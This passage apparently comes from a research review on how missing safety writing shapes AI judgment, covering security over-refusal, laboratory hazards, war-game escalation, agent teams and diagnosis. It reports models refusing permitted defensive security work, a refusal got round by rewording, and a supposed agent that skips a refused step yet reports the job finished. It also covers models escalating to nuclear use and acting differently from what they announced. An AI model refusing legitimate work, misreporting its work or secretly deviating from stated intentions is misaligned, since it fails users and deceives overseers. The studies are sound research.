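| Contains a security keyword such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Contains no such keyword | 11.2% |
| States that the user is authorized, for example as a member of the defending team | 21.8% |
| Makes no such statement | 11.6% |
| Contains a keyword and states authorization | 50.0% |
| Asks for help with system hardening | 43.8% |
| Asks for help with malware analysis | 34.3% |
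| Asks for help with log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests with security keywords 2.72 times as often as requests without them. They refused most often on system hardening, the plainly defensive work of closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

Some of the gap may come from the tasks, because the students often asked for different things in the requests with and without keywords, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two sets as equivalent in meaning. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers had requests reworded to remove any mention of authorization while keeping the technical content. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train people for a competition. Llama refused the original request, but explained how to build the program after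 a light rewording that called the event a "challenge".

Llama must already have known how to build it, so missing text can't explain that refusal. Developers teach models to refuse during post-training, and the threefold difference between Claude and Llama is consistent with developers making different choices at that stage. Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why stating authorization backfires. The statement may mark the request as sensitive, or models may have learned that people who want to misuse them often claim to be authorized.

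The models probably refuse requests whose overall meaning is close to that of harmful requests, and a defender's questions are bound to be close to an attacker's. The models don't seem to rely on a list of forbidden words. A simple classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole request predicted refusals fairly well (0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while one that used only the keywords and the statements of authorization scored 0.57, little better than chance.

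Missing text can also cause over-refusal, as it did in the models trained without medical documents, but those models had little medical knowledge to offer. In security, any shortage is more likely to be in the post-training examples. If developers have many examples of attackers' requests and few of working defenders' requests, models will learn poorly which requests to refuse. Companies tend to keep their defenders' conversations as private as their incident reports.

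The measured refusal rates are probably too high. The software that counted refusals agreed with human readers on 80% of 200 checked answers, and it mostly erred by marking helpful answers as refusals. Newer models may also behave differently. The invented retailer's engineer could get around a refusal by rewording the question, but an automated agent might skip the refused step and report the job as finished.

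### Laboratory hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on safety in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. The test has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. For each scenario, models had to list the hazards or predict the consequences of a particular unsafe action.

GPT-4o answered 86.6% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. The best score for listing hazards was 67.9%, by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the best for predicting consequences was 85.9%, by DeepSeek-R1. The newest models in the published results came out in early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026, and the pattern of mistakes is more useful.

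Models were better at naming common hazards (70.3% on average) than at identifying the most likely accidents (56.4%) or what people might do wrong (52.9%). Zhou and colleagues examined the errors in multiple-choice answers and found that the most common cause was misjudging which danger mattered most. In a scenario where students heat flammable solvents in open containers, GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour.

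This test can't show whether missing incident reports caused these mistakes, though they might have, since such reports record which accidents happen and what people did beforehand. The test's questions come from textbooks and from published guidance by the World Health Organization and the US workplace safety regulator. Experts wrote the expected answers to the scenarios with help from GPT-4o, rather than taking them from counts of real accidents. A model could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the experts about what is likely, even if accident records would support the model.

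Some errors look like gaps in knowledge. Short hints about the topic raised the score of Vicuna 13B, a small open model, by almost 23 points in one version of the test. The same hints helped the large commercial models little and sometimes lowered their scores, which suggests those models already knew the material.

Answer length affected the scores too. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-4o partly because it listed more hazards and so matched more of the expected ones. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o scored higher. A ward manager's chatbot might likewise leave out a hazard it could have identified, because it was post-trained to keep answers short.

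Retrieval often lowered scores, even for the best models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that general safety guidance, though accurate, distracted the models from the details of each scenario. Retrieval worked much better in the hazardous biology experiment, where the supplied abstract contained the answer. A general manual may therefore help the ward manager less than one report about the same two bags. Further training on some of the benchmark's own questions helped more than retrieval. It brought a Llama model with 8 billion parameters almost level with DeepSeek-R1 at identifying hazards, although the model may partly have learned the kind of list that graders scored highly.

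### War games and the literature on escalation

The clearest published claim that an unbalanced literature distorts models' judgment comes from research on war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models make decisions for eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers hypothesized that this tendency might come from the field of international relations, which pays more attention to how countries escalate conflicts than to how they de-escalate them, but said the hypothesis needed testing.

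The idea is similar to the public record of the invented hospitals. Historians write books about crises that became wars, but a dispute that two diplomats settled over lunch may leave only a classified memo.

Newer models also escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

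In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for use on the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

One possible reason, which Payne mentions, is the large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Alternatively, models may not feel the fear that restrained human leaders, or they may simply have been calculating how to win. The tournament can't distinguish between these explanations.

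Payne's study shows that the situation strongly affects how GPT-5.2 behaves. In games without a deadline, the model was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The training text was the same, so it can't account for the change. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

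The game itself may also have caused the refusal to concede. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and every match ended with a winner and a loser. A player who only wants to win has little reason to give up territory, but a real president might do so to save a city.

Post-training could explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline. Payne suggests that training a model to give answers people find harmless makes it reluctant to use violence, though the prospect of certain defeat can overcome that reluctance. Payne could not check this explanation without access to OpenAI's training records. Even when facing certain defeat, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice, both times because the game randomly made its chosen action more severe to simulate an accident.

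The tournament had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes by the user can substantially reduce escalation without retraining. The hypothesis about the literature could still be true, because instructions can override a bad tendency learned in training.

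None of these war-game experiments tests the hypothesis, because none compared models trained on different writing about conflict. The closest test is by Tice and colleagues, who changed what models read about AI and found that the models' choices changed too. Researchers could run a similar test on war by training one copy of a model on histories of crises that escalated and another on the same amount of text about crises that leaders defused. Both copies would then play the same war games.

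They should also ask each copy how likely a given type of crisis is to end in war, and compare the answers with the historical record. A model might correctly predict that most crises end peacefully and still launch a strike because its instructions are to win. In that case it would have learned accurate expectations from the literature, and the fault would lie in its instructions or post-training.

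### Agents in teams

Models can also make worse decisions in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine running on the same model, with a project manager dividing the work among eight programmers.

One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

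Nobody can meet both goals. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis, so the software has to catch 27. Even if it treats only those 27, the average cost is

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

With a $1,000 limit, the software can treat at most 14 patients and will miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents therefore have to choose between staying within the budget and missing fewer cases.

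Teams of agents chose the patients less often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the software than when one agent wrote it alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. More capable models did not reliably make safer teams, although Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, on a second job, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

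Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, so they found fewer of its dangerous failures. When they did find one, they were less likely to fix it if it was outside their part of the work.

The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. The researchers also had the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work.

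The table gives the improvement over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught. The last column is a statistical estimate of how much of that improvement remains after accounting for whether anyone tested the software, found a failure and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement, in points | Improvement left after accounting for these actions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 | 4 |
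| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead seems to work mainly by getting somebody to check and repair the software, while the specification probably works by making each programmer more cautious. Only the two together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

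This is fairly strong evidence that the models already had the knowledge they needed. One agent on the same model made safer choices without help. The safety lead received a responsibility and some authority, but no new facts about sepsis. Even the specification came from the project manager, which ran on the same model as the rest of the team.

The gap is better established than its explanation. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded what the agents had done, with access to the outcome of each run, so hindsight could have biased its judgments. It had to support each judgment with a quotation, which limits this risk. In the news task, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models in the study came from Anthropic.

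Missing safety writing could still matter indirectly, because internal procedures like the retailer's playbook often assign responsibilities. The researchers had to instruct the project manager to appoint a safety lead. Perhaps models were trained on too few real procedures to do this without being told, although there is plenty of public writing about safety officers and chains of command.

An easy test would be to ask the same model how a hospital should organise nine human programmers for this job. If it recommends a safety lead but doesn't appoint one when it runs the team itself, it isn't in the habit of applying what it knows.

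### Diagnosis from published cases

AI systems can show good judgment in medicine even though hospitals keep patient records confidential. In a diagnostic study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, a system called MAI-DxO did far better than physicians. It coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

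*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, requires some of the same skills as handling an incident. The system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when it knows enough to stop. The researchers also count the cost of the tests, so a system can't order everything without raising its total.

Most of this ability comes from the underlying models. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the hard cases right by itself. Microsoft's system raised that to 85.5% while spending slightly less on tests, or reached 79.9% for less than a third of the cost.

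Published case reports probably help models a great deal. The hard cases come from a long-running series in which doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital explain how they reasoned through a patient's illness. A model that has read many such discussions can learn how an expert moves from a symptom to the next question, even if it has never seen an ordinary hospital file. Full accident investigation reports offer similar material in aviation, but in cybersecurity, lawyers often prevent breach investigators from producing comparable reports.

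Models may have read some of the test cases during training, since the journal publishes them. The emergency cases help check whether this affected the scores, because models are much less likely to have seen them. Nori and colleagues took these cases from anonymised hospital records that researchers can obtain only after completing training and signing an agreement. The system scored almost as well on them.

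That result is also evidence against a simple version of the worry about selective publication. Journals favour rare and puzzling illnesses, so a model that judged likelihood by counting published cases would diagnose rare diseases too often and do badly in an emergency department, where this system did well.

The comparison still makes the system look somewhat better than it is. The physicians were generalists working alone, while in practice specialists or whole teams would handle the hardest cases. The patients were simulated, and a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee good treatment. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will use the system.

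Besides case reports, medical researchers publish figures on how common each disease is and how often each test gives a wrong result, so a model can correct for the overrepresentation of rare cases in journals. Much of safety work lacks such figures. For mislabelled infusion bags, they would have to include the ones that nurses catch.
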